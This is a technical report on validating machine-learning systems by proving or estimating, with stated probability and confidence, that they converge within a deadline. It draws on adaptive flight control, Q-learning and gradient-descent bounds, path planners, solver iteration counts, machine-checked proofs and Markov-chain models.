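# Validating machine-learning systems by showing they converge to a solution within a deadline

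## What it means to converge to a solution by a deadline

Some machine-learning systems are safe only if they reach a solution in time. One way to validate such a system is to show that, with a stated probability, it converges before a deadline. Flight control is the clearest example.

An aircraft that loses the use of an aileron, one of the hinged wing surfaces that roll it, may still be controllable with its remaining surfaces and engines, but its old control settings no longer suit it. *Development of Advanced Verification and Validation Procedures and Tools*, by Jacklin, Schumann and colleagues, describes an adaptive controller for this situation, which changes its own settings in flight as it learns to fly the plane with the surfaces that still work. According to the paper, the learning must become productive in as little as a few seconds. Finding the right settings after a minute may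 be no better than never finding them.

A successful simulator run would show that the controller can learn in time. A regulator would also want to know how often the controller learns too late across the damage, weather and sensor noise it is likely to meet, and how good the evidence for that figure is.

### The requirement in symbols

Both parts of that question fit on one line:

P(T ≤ D) ≥ 1 − ε, held with confidence 1 − δ.

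A system converges when it meets its convergence criterion, a measurable condition for having reached a solution, such as an error below a threshold or a state inside a target set. The convergence time, T, is the time or number of steps this takes. The deadline, D, is the latest time at which a solution is still useful for safety. The miss probability, P(T > D), is the chance that one run has not converged by the deadline, and engineers set a ceiling, ε, on it. The confidence, 1 − δ, measures how sure the evidence makes them that the miss probability is below ε.

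T can be treated as random even though the software is deterministic. Jacklin and colleagues accept that adaptive software will behave identically if it gets the same inputs and starts from the same initial conditions. In flight, the inputs vary because sensor noise differs from one second to the next and the controller's own commands change the data it learns from. Engineers also can't fix the initial conditions, because a pilot may switch the adaptive controller on in mid-air, or the system may reboot there. T therefore varies from run to run, and any probability attached to it holds only for stated operating conditions, meaning the range and distribution of inputs and environments that the claim assumes. A different mix of damage and turbulence gives a different probability of missing the deadline, even if the software is unchanged.

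Convergence time depends on how many iterations the learner needs and how long the flight computer takes for each one. Mathematicians usually bound the number of iterations, but the deadline is in seconds, so comparing the two also requires a bound on the computing time per iteration.

ε is the fraction of the aircraft controller's relearning episodes that may end too late. δ limits the probability that a system exceeding that fraction would produce test results this good. The two are easy to confuse because both are small probabilities subtracted from one. *Worst-Case Convergence Time of ML Algorithms via Extreme Value Theory* (Tizpaz-Niari and Sankaranarayanan, 2024) cites a rule of thumb that illustrates the difference. If K runs in a row (at least 30) all converge on time, the "rule of three" gives a 95% confidence interval for the miss probability of 0 to 3/K. At the same 95% confidence,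 300 runs without a miss therefore support an ε of 1%, and 3,000 support an ε of 0.1%.

The same 300 clean runs also support a looser ceiling of 2% with about 99.8% confidence, because a system that missed one deadline in fifty would produce 300 independent clean runs only about 0.2% of the time. Reading "95% confidence" as "on time in 95% of runs" can understate or overstate what the tests show. At 95% confidence, 300 clean runs support an on-time rate of at least 99%, but 30 clean runs support only a rate of at least 90%. More testing can shrink δ or justify a smaller ε, but it does not make the aircraft more likely to recover.

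Jacklin (2008) notes in *Closing the Certification Gaps in Adaptive Flight Control Software* that certifiers often want failure rates below 10⁻⁹ for a single system without redundancy. If ailerons seldom fail, ε can be much larger than 10⁻⁹, because the chance that an aileron fails and the controller then converges late is the product of two small numbers. But ε could still be small enough that a few hundred test runs would seem too few.

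### Three things that can converge

Engineers use the word "converge" for at least three different events, and "solution" and "deadline" change their meaning with each.

The failed aileron calls for convergence of a learner's parameters, the adjustable numbers inside it, such as the weights of a neural network. At every step the learner compares what its current model predicted with what the sensors measured, and then corrects itself:

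new parameters = old parameters + learning gain × error.

The solution is a set of values that describes the aircraft's current condition, and the deadline is how long the aircraft stays recoverable while those values are still wrong.

Converging to a solution can mean that a learner's weights reach the correct values or that its error becomes small. Jacklin gives the example of a single artificial neuron that adds six weighted inputs to produce one output. Determining the six weights requires the outputs for at least six linearly independent sets of inputs, but real inputs are often related. For example, a designer may add the square of another input to improve the fit, or two accelerometers on the same wing may measure the same acceleration. Many sets of weights may then fit the data, or the learning may never settle. This is a reason to define convergence by the error, which engineers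 can measure, rather than by the weights. The error criterion is weaker, because a learner can meet it with the wrong weights.

An optimiser or a planner converges in another sense. It runs, returns an answer and ends. Tizpaz-Niari and Sankaranarayanan define the convergence of a training algorithm as reaching a state that satisfies one of its stopping criteria, and the same definition works for a planner that searches for a path. The solution is the answer the planner returns, such as a path that avoids every obstacle. The deadline is the moment when the vehicle must commit to a path.

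Stopping criteria should be examined closely before anyone bases a safety argument on them. Tizpaz-Niari and Sankaranarayanan give a tolerance and a number of iterations as examples. An algorithm that halts after 1,000 iterations will always have "converged" by iteration 1,000, whatever it has found by then, so its convergence time is predictable but gives no evidence that it has reached a solution.

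When a trained network steers a physical system, the network stays fixed and the system converges. Tizpaz-Niari and Sankaranarayanan treat this as a separate case, "inference convergence". In their example, a robot's network predicts the next action at each step, and the convergence time is the time the robot takes to get from its initial state to a final one. The solution is a target set of states, such as those in which a vehicle has stopped short of an obstacle. The obstacle sets the deadline there, and T covers the whole manoeuvre, even though the network may need only a millisecond to compute each action.

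A machine that learns can have more than one convergence time, because the physical system and the learning can each converge. *Challenges in the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (van Wesel and Goodloe, 2017) uses the example of an automatic gearbox that learns when to change gear through reinforcement learning, which is trial and error guided by rewards. During training, the gearbox earns a reward for bringing the car to 30 metres per second, with a larger reward for getting there sooner, and a big penalty if the car hasn't reached that speed after 40 seconds. The physical system therefore has a target set and a time limit. The paper's list of safety requirements also includes two about the learning itself, that convergence "should be guaranteed" and that the rate of convergence should be bounded. These are separate from the time limit on the car, which could reach its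 target speed in 20 seconds while the gearbox's parameters were still drifting.

Jacklin and colleagues describe the same gap in adaptive control. Partly correct parameters may give very good control long before learning is complete. The controller then has no need to vary its commands, the sensors pick up little except noise, and learning can stall or go wrong. Engineers can keep it going by adding small deliberate disturbances to the commands, although Jacklin notes that this degrades steady control. The people on board need the aircraft to recover, and converged parameters are only a means to that. A validation argument is therefore incomplete if it proves either convergence or recovery and silently assumes the other.

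### Why fixed-behaviour assurance does not fit

Which of these convergence times matters for safety depends a good deal on when the system learns. Engineers train an offline learner during development and freeze it before use, while an online learner keeps changing in operation. Van Wesel and Goodloe point out that some systems do both, training offline to get a good starting point and learning online to adapt to where they are deployed. The US Federal Aviation Administration's 2024 *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* makes the same distinction but uses the terms "learned" and "learning" AI, because "online" might suggest a connection to the internet.

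If an offline learner takes a week longer to train than planned, the delay holds up the project but endangers no one. Its safety deadlines apply after training, when the frozen network has to bring a machine to a target state. An online learner has to get its parameters right while the machine is already moving, and the learning and the motion disturb each other.

Ordinary software assurance works reasonably well for the frozen system. It includes verification, which checks a system against its specification, and validation, which checks that the system does what its use requires. Jacklin warns that developers may prove that their software does exactly what they designed it to do, then discover that they specified the wrong thing. A learning algorithm could pass verification by following its update rule exactly, but fail validation because it takes ten seconds to relearn an aircraft when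 only four are available.

Both activities assume that the software in service is the software that the engineers tested. Jacklin and colleagues cite DO-178B, the aviation guidance of the time, which requires fielded software to behave as it did during testing. An online learner does not meet this condition because it is designed to keep changing in service. Van Wesel and Goodloe observe that all conventional verification assumes a fixed algorithm, so continued learning invalidates earlier verification. Each update in effect produces a new, untested program. The FAA similarly concludes that engineers cannot qualify every version, so the assurance has to address the learning itself.

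A convergence guarantee is attractive because nobody can predict which parameters the controller will have after an aileron fails. Engineers can still specify how much error they will tolerate and how long the controller may take to get within that limit, then look for evidence that the learning process meets both requirements. Regulators have not settled what such evidence should look like. The European aviation regulator, EASA (2026), extended its draft guidance to reinforcement learning only in its latest proposal, which was open for comment until August 2026.

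### Where the demand came from

Jacklin and colleagues, who worked at two NASA research centres, presented their paper in September 2005, when NASA was developing neural-network flight controllers. They wanted reliable methods to guarantee that learning converges, that it converges quickly and that the learning algorithm stays stable. A higher learning gain moves the parameters further at each step, which tends to make learning faster but also unstable, so a designer cannot simply raise the gain until the controller meets its deadline.

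The same paper conceded that, in general, no analytical or formal method could guarantee convergence within a given time unless engineers made assumptions about the system's initial conditions and dynamics. Three years later, Jacklin still found no procedure that could reliably verify convergence to the correct solution in an acceptable time. Jacklin called such verification the crux of any acceptable certification plan because, apart from the learning, an adaptive controller is much like any other controller, and engineers already know how to check those. The usual proofs of stability were not enough, because they show that a system eventually settles but not how fast.

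The problem remained open at the end of the decade. In *Verification and Validation of Adaptive and Intelligent Systems with Flight Test Results*, Burken and Larson (2009) posed the problem of how to verify and validate an adaptive system in a piloted aircraft, in their case a modified F-15. Nguyen and Jacklin (2010), in *Stability, Convergence, and Verification and Validation Challenges*, again treated the convergence of neural flight control as a research problem.

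In January 2018, Nhan Nguyen, who led a control research group at NASA's Ames Research Center, wrote in *Verification and Validation Challenges for Adaptive Flight Control of Complex Autonomous Systems* that no analytical or formal method existed to verify that parameters converge to the correct solution within a given time. He added that learning may settle on a local optimum or not converge at all, and that incorrect learning is worse than none.

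The 2018 statement is one line on a conference slide, and it omits the 2005 qualification about assumptions. As written, it is probably too strong, since a rate of convergence can often be derived by assuming enough about the system. The practical objection still holds, because, as Jacklin had already pointed out, the standard stability proofs need a mathematical description of the aircraft, which may no longer hold after damage. Adaptive controllers are meant for exactly those situations. The statement also concerns only parameters, and the prospects may be better for a planner that must return a path or a frozen network that must bring a vehicle to rest.

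### The kinds of evidence

In 2008 Jacklin described researchers exploring two routes, mathematical analysis and high-fidelity simulation. Each has since split into different methods. A proof about the learning algorithm can cover every run that satisfies its assumptions without sampling, so the uncertainty lies in the assumptions rather than in δ. With a probabilistic model of the whole system, engineers can calculate the miss probability directly, but the result is only as good as the model. Repeated runs require less theory but always leave some δ, and showing a very small ε requires a very large number of runs. To reduce that number, statisticians can fit a distribution to the slowest runs observed and use it to predict even slower ones. This method, known as tail extrapolation, works only if the tail keeps its shape beyond the data.

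A runtime monitor is a separate component that checks a stated property while the system operates. It can detect that the learning is running late and hand over to a fallback controller, a simpler one that the engineers already trust. This makes late learning less dangerous, provided that the handover finishes by the deadline D, so the monitor has to start the handover some time before D.

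## Mathematical proofs about the learning algorithm

A proof can cover more runs than anyone could test, but many convergence proofs don't show that a learner will meet a deadline. The oldest theorems about learning algorithms show only that a learner eventually reaches the right answer. They would still hold for a learner that did nothing for its first trillion steps, because a limit does not depend on how a sequence begins. Validating a system against a deadline requires a theorem stating that, after a specific number of steps n, the learner has met its convergence criterion with probability at least 1 − ε.

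### From "eventually" to a number of steps

Q-learning, the algorithm in van Wesel and Goodloe's gearbox example, has theorems of both kinds. It keeps a table with an entry Q(s, a) for every state s and action a. The entry estimates how much reward the system will collect if it takes action a in state s and acts as well as possible afterwards. Later rewards count for less, because the algorithm multiplies a reward k steps away by γᵏ, where the discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. When the system takes action a in state s, receives a reward r and lands in state s′, the algorithm changes one entry:

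new Q(s, a) = (1 − η) × old Q(s, a) + η × (r + γ × the largest Q(s′, a′) over all actions a′).

The step size η sets how far the entry moves towards the new evidence. The correct table, Q*, is the only one that this update leaves unchanged on average.

The classical proofs show that the table converges to Q* with probability 1 under certain conditions. The learner must keep trying every action in every state forever. The step sizes must have an infinite sum, so that the table can recover from any starting point, however bad, but their squares must have a finite sum, so that the noise dies out. Steps of 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on satisfy both. *Towards Formalizing Reinforcement Learning Theory* (Zhang, 2025) proves a version for a learner with a fixed policy, meaning a fixed rule for choosing actions. The policy must lead the learner through all the state-action pairs in no set cycle, and the step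 size at time t is 1/(t + 2)^ν, with ν between 2/3 and 1. This theorem doesn't give a deadline, because it doesn't state how many steps the learner needs to get close to Q*.

Li, Cai and colleagues (2021), in *Is Q-Learning Minimax Optimal?*, supply one. They assume rewards between 0 and 1, a γ of at least 1/2, and a simulator that produces a fresh sample for every state-action pair in each iteration. If every entry of the table has to be within e of its correct value, for some e no larger than 1, then the number of samples that suffices is of the order of

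|S||A| / ((1 − γ)⁴ e²),

where |S| is the number of states and |A| the number of actions. The paper uses ε for the error, here called e, and δ for the probability that the table is not accurate enough after n steps. That probability corresponds to the miss probability, ε, and not to the δ of statistical confidence.

### What the bound means for a deadline

For a small problem with 1,000 state-action pairs, γ = 0.99 and an error of 1, the formula gives 1,000 × 10⁸, or 10¹¹, samples. With this γ the values can range from 0 to 100, so an error of 1 is 1% of the scale. A simulator that produces a million samples a second would need about 28 hours, which is tolerable for an offline learner. A machine that makes 100 decisions a second and gathers one sample from each would need about 32 years.

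Even these figures understate what the theorem requires, because the formula leaves out several logarithmic factors and a constant that the proof does not specify. With the constant set to 1 and a miss probability of 0.001, the full condition requires about 10¹⁶ iterations, or 10¹⁹ samples. Li and colleagues wanted to know how the sample count scales with problem size, and logarithmic factors hardly matter for that purpose, but an engineer who wants to write n into a safety case has to include them.

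Some of the iterations are needed because of the algorithm itself. The same paper constructs a problem with four states and at most two actions in each, on which plain Q-learning needs about 1/((1 − γ)⁴e²) iterations, again ignoring constants and logarithms. It needs this many because its update uses the largest Q. If two actions are equally good but the estimates are noisy, the larger estimate will usually be too high, and the algorithm passes this error on to other entries. Model-based methods, which first estimate how the environment behaves and then compute a policy from that estimate, replace the factor (1 − γ)⁻⁴ with (1 − γ)⁻³, which would be 100 times smaller in the example. Whether a method that stores no model can do as well in every regime is an open question, according to *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Chi and colleagues, 2026).

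A designer could also make the proof much easier by lowering γ. At γ = 0.9, the leading term falls from 10¹¹ to 10⁷ samples, but the controller's planning horizon shrinks from roughly 100 steps to 10. At 100 decisions a second, 10 steps last a tenth of a second.

A machine in service learns from a single trajectory, because it has no simulator to supply every state-action pair in turn. For this case, Li and colleagues replace |S||A| with 1/μ, where μ is the long-run share of time that the learner spends on its rarest state-action pair. They add a second term for the time it takes until the starting point has little effect on the trajectory. The main term is still 10¹¹ if the learner visits all 1,000 pairs equally often, but it rises to 10¹⁴ if one pair turns up once in a million steps. This is a problem for a damaged aircraft, because its controller may have hardly ever visited the states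 that matter most.

The bound covers the worst problem of a given size and requires every entry in the table to be accurate. A real controller may do well long before every entry is accurate, because it only has to pick good actions in the states it encounters. The 32 years therefore don't predict how long learning will take, but a bound that large means that a general theorem about Q-learning can't support a deadline of a few seconds. A useful proof would have to assume much more about the machine.

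### The gearbox that assumes its own convergence

Van Wesel and Goodloe try to put such a theorem into the specification of a gearbox. The two requirements on the learning itself are guaranteed convergence (R7) and a bounded rate (R8). The paper's assumption AA1 reads, "Since the algorithm has a formal convergence guarantee, it is assumed to converge."

The argument looks circular. If AA1 is a premise, R7 follows at once and nobody has verified anything. The paper assumes AA1 because convergence proofs "might not work out in practice". On a more charitable reading, the theorem establishes R7 for an idealised Q-learner, and AA1 states that the real gearbox is close enough to the ideal. That argument isn't circular, but it leaves all the doubt in AA1, which nobody can check. The paper itself says there is no straightforward way to measure convergence in operation. The total reward over recent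 runs gives an estimate, but a drop may only mean that the learner is adapting to a new situation.

Replacing AA1 with the conditions of the theorem would be better, because engineers can examine those one at a time. Several of them look doubtful for this gearbox. The theorem assumes that the state contains everything that affects what happens next, but the gearbox's state consists of the gear, a rounded speed and the engine revolutions in steps of 500, so two cars in the same state can behave differently. Zhang's theorem and the single-trajectory bound both assume a fixed policy, but the gearbox usually takes the action with the highest current estimated value and occasionally a random one, so its policy changes as it learns. The classical conditions also require the step sizes to shrink towards zero, which will make an online learner slow to adapt when the clutch wears.

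AA1 provides no support for R8, because convergence without a rate is compatible with any delay. The general bound doesn't provide useful support either. If the gearbox rounds speed to whole metres per second up to 30, it has at most about 5,000 state-action pairs. With γ = 0.99, an error of 1 and ten decisions a second, the leading term of the bound is about 1,600 years of driving. Strictly speaking, this would satisfy R8, because R8 as written sets no numerical limit.

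### Gradient descent and very small miss probabilities

Most learners adjust a set of parameters rather than a table, usually by stochastic gradient descent. At each step, the algorithm uses a few noisy data points to estimate which direction reduces the error fastest, then moves the parameters slightly in that direction. Proofs about this method can be far more encouraging, at least if the error function is convex (bowl-shaped, with no false valleys) and smooth (its slope never changes abruptly).

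Li, Chen and Wang (2026), in *The Exact Time-Uniform Rate Frontier for Stochastic Gradient Descent*, prove a bound in which every constant is explicit. Suppose the parameters start within a distance R of the best ones, the noise in the slope has a scale σ, and the step size η is constant and no larger than 1/(2L), where L limits how fast the slope can change. Then, with probability at least 1 − ε, the error after n steps exceeds the lowest possible error by no more than

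2R²/(ηn) + 6σ²ηHₙ + 9σ²η ln(1/ε),

where Hₙ = 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/n. The first term is what remains of the bad start. The other two come from noise, and a smaller step size reduces them but makes the first term larger.

The deadline depends on the miss probability only through a logarithm, which matters a great deal for safety work. With R, σ and L all equal to 1 and the best choice of η, getting within 0.1 of the lowest error takes about 108,000 steps for a miss probability of 0.001 and about 211,000 for 10⁻⁹, the figure certifiers often have in mind. The deadline less than doubles, although the miss probability is a million times smaller. Showing the same improvement by testing would take far more extra work.

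This result depends on the theorem's assumption that large errors in the slope are about as rare as they would be under a bell curve. If the noise merely has a finite variance, occasional huge errors can move the parameters far from the solution. *From Imperfect Information to Controlled Steps* (2026) contains an otherwise well-behaved example in which the number of steps grows at least as fast as 1/√ε. Reducing ε from 0.001 to 10⁻⁹ then multiplies that minimum by 1,000. For some convex problems, *On the Last-Iterate Convergence of Clipped Gradient Methods* (2026) cites a faster-growing lower bound on the number of steps one particular algorithm needs, which is proportional to 1/ε when the noise has finite variance.

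A simple remedy is gradient clipping. Designers choose a threshold λ, and whenever the estimated slope v is longer than λ, the algorithm shortens it to length λ and keeps its direction. This limits how far one freak sensor reading can move the parameters. Clipping restores the logarithm, which *From Imperfect Information to Controlled Steps* proves for functions that need not be convex. *Tight Lower Bounds and Optimal Algorithms for Stochastic Nonconvex Optimization* (2025) also obtains high-probability guarantees under heavy-tailed noise, by clipping both the slope and the change in the slope from one step to the next. A certifier reading such a proof should probably check the noise assumption first, because sensor faults and gusts are the kind of events that produce heavy tails.

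A theorem about step 108,000 applies only to a learner that runs for exactly 108,000 steps. Many systems instead stop when the error looks low enough, and Li, Chen and Wang point out that a guarantee for a predetermined step does not justify a stopping rule that depends on the data. Each additional check gives the error another chance to look low by luck. They therefore study bounds that hold at all steps simultaneously, and find that these are slightly weaker. The error can shrink at nearly the rate √(log n / n), but no schedule of step sizes attains that rate exactly. An aircraft also needs bounds that hold at all steps, because it must stay under control after the deadline as well as at it.

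### Why no short deadline covers every dataset

Training a neural network is generally not a convex problem, and proofs for non-convex functions guarantee only that the algorithm reaches a stationary point, where the slope is close to zero. That point could be the best solution, a poor local minimum or a flat stretch on the way down. If a designer uses a small slope as the convergence criterion, the network may provably meet it by the deadline and still be useless.

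A more demanding criterion is that the network should fit its training data. Avrim Blum and Ronald Rivest showed in the late 1980s that deciding whether any weights fit a given set of examples is NP-complete, even for a network of three neurons that each output one of two values depending on whether a weighted sum passes a threshold. A method that always solved this problem in polynomial time (time that grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size) could also be used to solve the travelling salesman problem and many others in polynomial time. Computer scientists generally assume that no such method exists (P ≠ NP). If they are right, every training algorithm will miss any polynomial deadline on some datasets. Under a slightly stronger assumption, this limit also applies to randomised algorithms, because one that succeeded half the time on every solvable dataset could be rerun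 until its chance of failure was negligible.

In 2023 Daniel Bertschinger and colleagues extended the result to networks more like modern ones. They proved that finding the best weights for a network with one hidden layer is at least as hard as any problem in NP, even with only two inputs and two outputs. They also showed that the best weights can be irrational numbers, which no computer stores exactly. Both theorems hold regardless of the hardware or training method.

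These results apply less widely in practice than they might seem to. They concern the worst dataset, and people train enormous networks every day on very different data. They also describe how difficulty grows with size. Blum and Rivest let the number of inputs increase without limit, while a flight controller has a fixed number. The results do rule out a guarantee that makes no assumptions about the data. A proof that a network will train by a deadline therefore has to state the operating conditions under which the data are easy enough to train on, and somebody has to show that the aircraft stays within them.

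Another response is to fix the deadline and let the accuracy vary. *Time-Constrained Learning* (Filho, Laber and colleagues, 2022) defines the task as producing the most accurate model possible within a time limit. Its algorithm trains on a small set of examples, tests the model on new ones, enlarges the set and trains again. In the experiments, one-fifth of the added examples were, as far as possible, ones the current model had got wrong, and the rest were random. If training time grows with the square of the number of examples, the size of the final training set is proportional to the cube root of the time limit when examples are added one at a time, but to the square root when the set doubles each round. Across five kinds of learner and 20 datasets, the algorithm consistently beat random sampling and a rival method.

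Such a system always has an answer by the deadline if it completes its first round in time, but the answer may not be good enough. Filho and colleagues keep the model whose 95% confidence interval for accuracy has the highest lower limit. At the deadline, a controller could switch to a fallback if that limit were below a threshold. The limit would be somewhat optimistic, because the algorithm picks the best of several noisy estimates and the 95% applies to each estimate separately.

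### Random search and restarts

Path planners often have much better guarantees than networks, because a solution is easy to recognise and each random attempt has some chance of finding one. A probabilistic roadmap planner picks random positions that a robot could occupy, links neighbouring positions where no obstacle lies between them, and looks for a path through these links from start to goal.

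The proof that this works is short. Suppose that some path exists that stays at least a distance R from every obstacle. Place k balls of radius R/2 along it, with neighbouring centres no more than R/2 apart. Any two points in neighbouring balls both lie within R of the same centre, so the line between them is free of obstacles. The planner therefore succeeds once every ball contains a random point. If a random point lands in any given ball with probability at least p, then after n points

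probability of failure ≤ k(1 − p)ⁿ.

The failure probability shrinks exponentially as the number of points grows. With 20 balls and p = 0.001, about 9,900 points reduce it to one in a thousand, and about 16,800 reduce it to one in a million.

The value of p depends on the width of the gap, which nobody knows before seeing the obstacles. For a robot arm with six joints, the space of positions has six dimensions, so halving R divides p by 2⁶ = 64 and doubles the number of balls. The planner then needs about 680,000 points for a failure probability of 0.001. If no path exists, the planner will search until someone stops it, so failing to find a path by the deadline doesn't show whether the problem is impossible or just hard. A deadline guarantee therefore has to include a minimum clearance among its operating conditions.

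Random searches also tend to have heavy-tailed run times. Most runs finish quickly, but a few make an unlucky choice early on and take far longer. Restarting is often the best remedy. Suppose a run succeeds within 10 milliseconds with probability 0.2. If the system stops each unsuccessful run at that point and starts again with new random numbers, the probability that it still has no solution after 31 runs, or 310 milliseconds, is 0.8³¹, about 0.001. If it instead lets the first run continue, and the probability that the run is still searching falls as one over the square root of the elapsed time, the probability that it has no solution after 310 milliseconds is 0.8/√31, about 14%.

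Restarts don't help if every run needs longer than the cut-off to succeed. When the distribution of run times is unknown, designers can vary the cut-off. Michael Luby, Alistair Sinclair and David Zuckerman showed in 1993 that runs of length 1, 1, 2, 1, 1, 2, 4 and so on have an expected total time within a logarithmic factor of that of the best possible restart strategy.

New random numbers make the runs independent on a given map, but the calculation also requires the success probability to be 0.2 on that map. Suppose one map in five always yields a path within 10 milliseconds and the other four never do. The average success rate over all maps is still 0.2, but all 31 restarts fail on 80% of maps. Even on a single map, a small error in the estimated probability matters. If the true probability is 0.15, the chance that all 31 runs fail rises from 0.1% to about 0.65%.

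### Optimisers with certified iteration counts

Some controllers already run an iterative algorithm under a deadline, with a proven limit on the number of iterations and no probability of missing the deadline. In model predictive control, the controller plans its next control inputs by solving a small optimisation problem at every control step. The problem is often to minimise a convex quadratic function while keeping the inputs within their limits.

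Only the machine's measured state changes in the optimization problem from one control step to the next. The designers chose the rest, so they can calculate the objective's greatest and smallest curvature, L and μ, before the machine runs. They can also calculate the greatest possible distance from the starting guess to the solution, over all the states the controller is supposed to handle. If each iteration takes a gradient descent step of size 1/L and then brings the controls back within their limits, the distance to the solution is multiplied by at most 1 − μ/L each time. With L/μ = 100, reducing that distance a thousandfold takes at most 688 iterations. For accelerated methods, the bound on iterations depends on roughly the square root of L/μ instead of L/μ itself.

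Active-set solvers guess which limits the solution will reach and correct the guess as they run. In 2017, Gionata Cimini and Alberto Bemporad showed how to compute the exact maximum number of iterations these solvers need, by dividing the possible states into regions in which the solver takes the same sequence of steps. Where no such count is available, researchers may estimate a guarantee from sample problems. In either case, engineers still have to convert iterations into seconds.

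This works because the function being minimised is known. A learning algorithm must estimate its function from noisy data, and after an aileron fails, nobody knows the quantities corresponding to L, μ and the distance to the solution. Designers who want a certified iteration count might therefore keep the part that must finish on time as a convex problem, and let learning adjust the model it uses more slowly. The count then remains valid only if the learned changes keep L and μ within the limits the designers assumed.

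### Proofs that a computer has checked

A safety argument based on a theorem depends on the theorem's proof being correct. Convergence proofs for learning algorithms are long, and reviewers miss errors. Zhang lists several cases, including a peer-reviewed paper on actor-critic methods (a family of reinforcement learning algorithms) whose authors later wrote in an erratum that its main result was wrong, and a standard textbook whose second edition repaired a major gap in the first.

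Proof assistants such as Lean, Coq and Isabelle can check every step of a proof mechanically. Earlier researchers had used Coq and Isabelle to verify a general theorem that implies one older version of Q-learning converges, but nobody had gone on to verify the convergence of Q-learning itself. Zhang did so in Lean in 2025, for the single-trajectory case. One step, about the expected value of a future sample given the past, took roughly 1,000 lines of code, a tenth of the project, although a human reader would accept it immediately.

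Zhang verified only eventual convergence, so the result gives no deadline. The paper describes a route to convergence rates and high-probability bounds but does not formalise them. Work on gradient methods has gone further. Li, Chen and Wang accompany their results on stochastic gradient descent with a Lean formalisation. *A Domain-Specific Harness for End-to-End Automation of Optimization Research* (2026) describes an automated system that verified the convergence rate of a new accelerated gradient method in 7,384 lines of Lean.

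The human labour required is also falling fast. Zhang, who started with no knowledge of Lean, needed three months of part-time work with help from language models, and judged in November 2025 that the models could not have done the project with little human help. By September 2026, Wang, Li and Yuan (2026), in *ProofLoom*, had a fully automated system of AI agents that writes the Lean version of a published algorithm, its theorem and its proof. It completed 33 of these formalisations, mostly in stochastic optimisation, and found 28 errors, gaps and mismatches in the published sources.

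One of them shows how an error of this kind could affect a safety case. A textbook lemma assumes that a function is smooth inside the set of allowed parameters, but its proof evaluates the function at a point that may lie outside that set. ProofLoom repaired the argument by adding an assumption, then completed the convergence proofs that depend on the lemma. The conclusion therefore holds for fewer problems than the book claimed, and an engineer relying on the printed version could have applied it to a system it does not cover.

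Automated systems may prove a slightly different theorem from the one intended. Lean checks that the conclusion follows from the assumptions, but not that the assumptions match those in the source. ProofLoom uses a separate AI reviewer to check this. In a test on 43 difficult cases, the full system made one incorrect repair, and without the reviewer it made six. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that repeated errors by the language models could still change the meaning of a theorem.

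A proof's assumptions matter more to a certifier than its length. A Lean theorem about gradient descent usually assumes exact real arithmetic and a specific kind of noise. A flight computer rounds its numbers, and its sensors may fail in ways that the noise model leaves out. Engineers can account for rounding with further proofs about the code, but only measurements of the aircraft can show whether the noise assumption is true.

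## Calculating the probability from a model of the system

Engineers can calculate the probability of missing a deadline from a model of the particular system, which often lets them justify a shorter deadline than a general theorem allows. The calculation needs no test runs, so the result has no δ.

### Finite models

The simplest model of this kind is a Markov chain. It consists of a list of states and, for every pair of states s and s′, the probability P(s, s′) that a system in s moves to s′ in one step. This probability does not depend on how the system reached s. Some of the states form the target set, and the convergence time T is the number of steps until the system first enters it. The deadline requirement is then a time-bounded reachability property: from a given starting state, the system reaches the target set within D steps with probability at least 1 − ε.

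The calculation runs backwards from the deadline. Let R(k, s) be the probability that a system in state s reaches the target within k more steps. If s is already in the target, R(k, s) is 1. If s is outside the target and no steps remain, it is 0. In every other case it is an average over the possible next states:

R(k, s) = sum over all s′ of P(s, s′) × R(k − 1, s′).

Working up from k = 0 to k = D gives P(T ≤ D) for every starting state at once.

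Take a procedure that must pass four stages in order. Each attempt at a stage succeeds with probability 0.5, and after a failure the procedure tries the same stage again. The state is the number of stages still to pass, and the recursion gives these probabilities of finishing in time:

| Attempts left | 1 stage to pass | 2 stages | 3 stages | 4 stages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.500 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
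| 2 | 0.750 | 0.250 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.875 | 0.500 | 0.125 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.938 | 0.688 | 0.313 | 0.063 |
| 8 | 0.996 | 0.965 | 0.855 | 0.637 |
| 16 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.998 | 0.989 |

For example, suppose there are two stages to pass and four attempts left. After the next attempt, three attempts are left, with one stage to pass if it succeeded and two if it failed. The probability of passing both stages is therefore 0.5 × 0.875 + 0.5 × 0.500 = 0.688.

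A stage takes two attempts on average, so the whole procedure takes eight. But the probability of finishing within a deadline of eight attempts is only 0.637. A deadline of 16 attempts raises it to 0.989. Reducing the probability of missing the deadline to one in a thousand takes 21 attempts, and reducing it to 10⁻⁹ takes 44.

The answer is also sensitive to the success rate. If the true rate is 0.3, the mean rises to 13.3 attempts, still below 16, but the probability of finishing within 16 attempts falls to 0.754. A bound on the mean therefore does not guarantee that the system will meet a deadline, even one later than the mean.

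### A language model in a loop with a verifier

*The 4/δ Bound* (Dantas, Cordeiro and colleagues, 2025) applies this four-stage chain to software that a language model writes and a verifier checks. The model has to generate the code, get it to compile and find loop invariants (facts that stay true on every pass through a loop), and then an automatic solver has to prove the result correct. The paper writes δ for the chance that one attempt at a stage succeeds, but this report uses q because δ already stands for something else.

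The main theorem gives the mean number of attempts as 4/q, and Dantas and colleagues recommend using this figure to set timeouts. At q = 0.5, the timeout would be eight attempts, which would stop 36% of runs before they finished.

The paper reports 90,000 simulated trials, 10,000 for each of nine values of q from 0.1 to 0.9. Each trial added four random numbers drawn from the distribution that the theorem assumes, without running a language model or verifier, and all 90,000 took about a tenth of a second to compute. Every trial finished, and the average for each q was within 0.6% of 4/q. This agreement shows that the sampling code works, but it isn't evidence that a language model behaves like the chain. The paper leaves tests on real models to future work.

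The 99th percentile from the simulations is more useful for a deadline. It was 17 attempts at q = 0.5 and 30 at q = 0.3, and the recursion gives the same values.

The paper's formula for long runs is wrong. It states that P(T > k) is at most α(1 − q)ᵏ, where α doesn't depend on k. At q = 0.5, α is about 8, so the formula puts the chance of needing more than 16 attempts at no more than about 0.0001. The true value is 0.0106, roughly a hundred times larger. A run is still going after k attempts if it has had three successes or fewer, and the formula leaves out a factor of about k³/6 for the number of ways to place three successes among k attempts. An engineer who used the formula to find a timeout with a miss probability of 0.001 would choose 13 attempts, and 4.6% of runs would miss that deadline.

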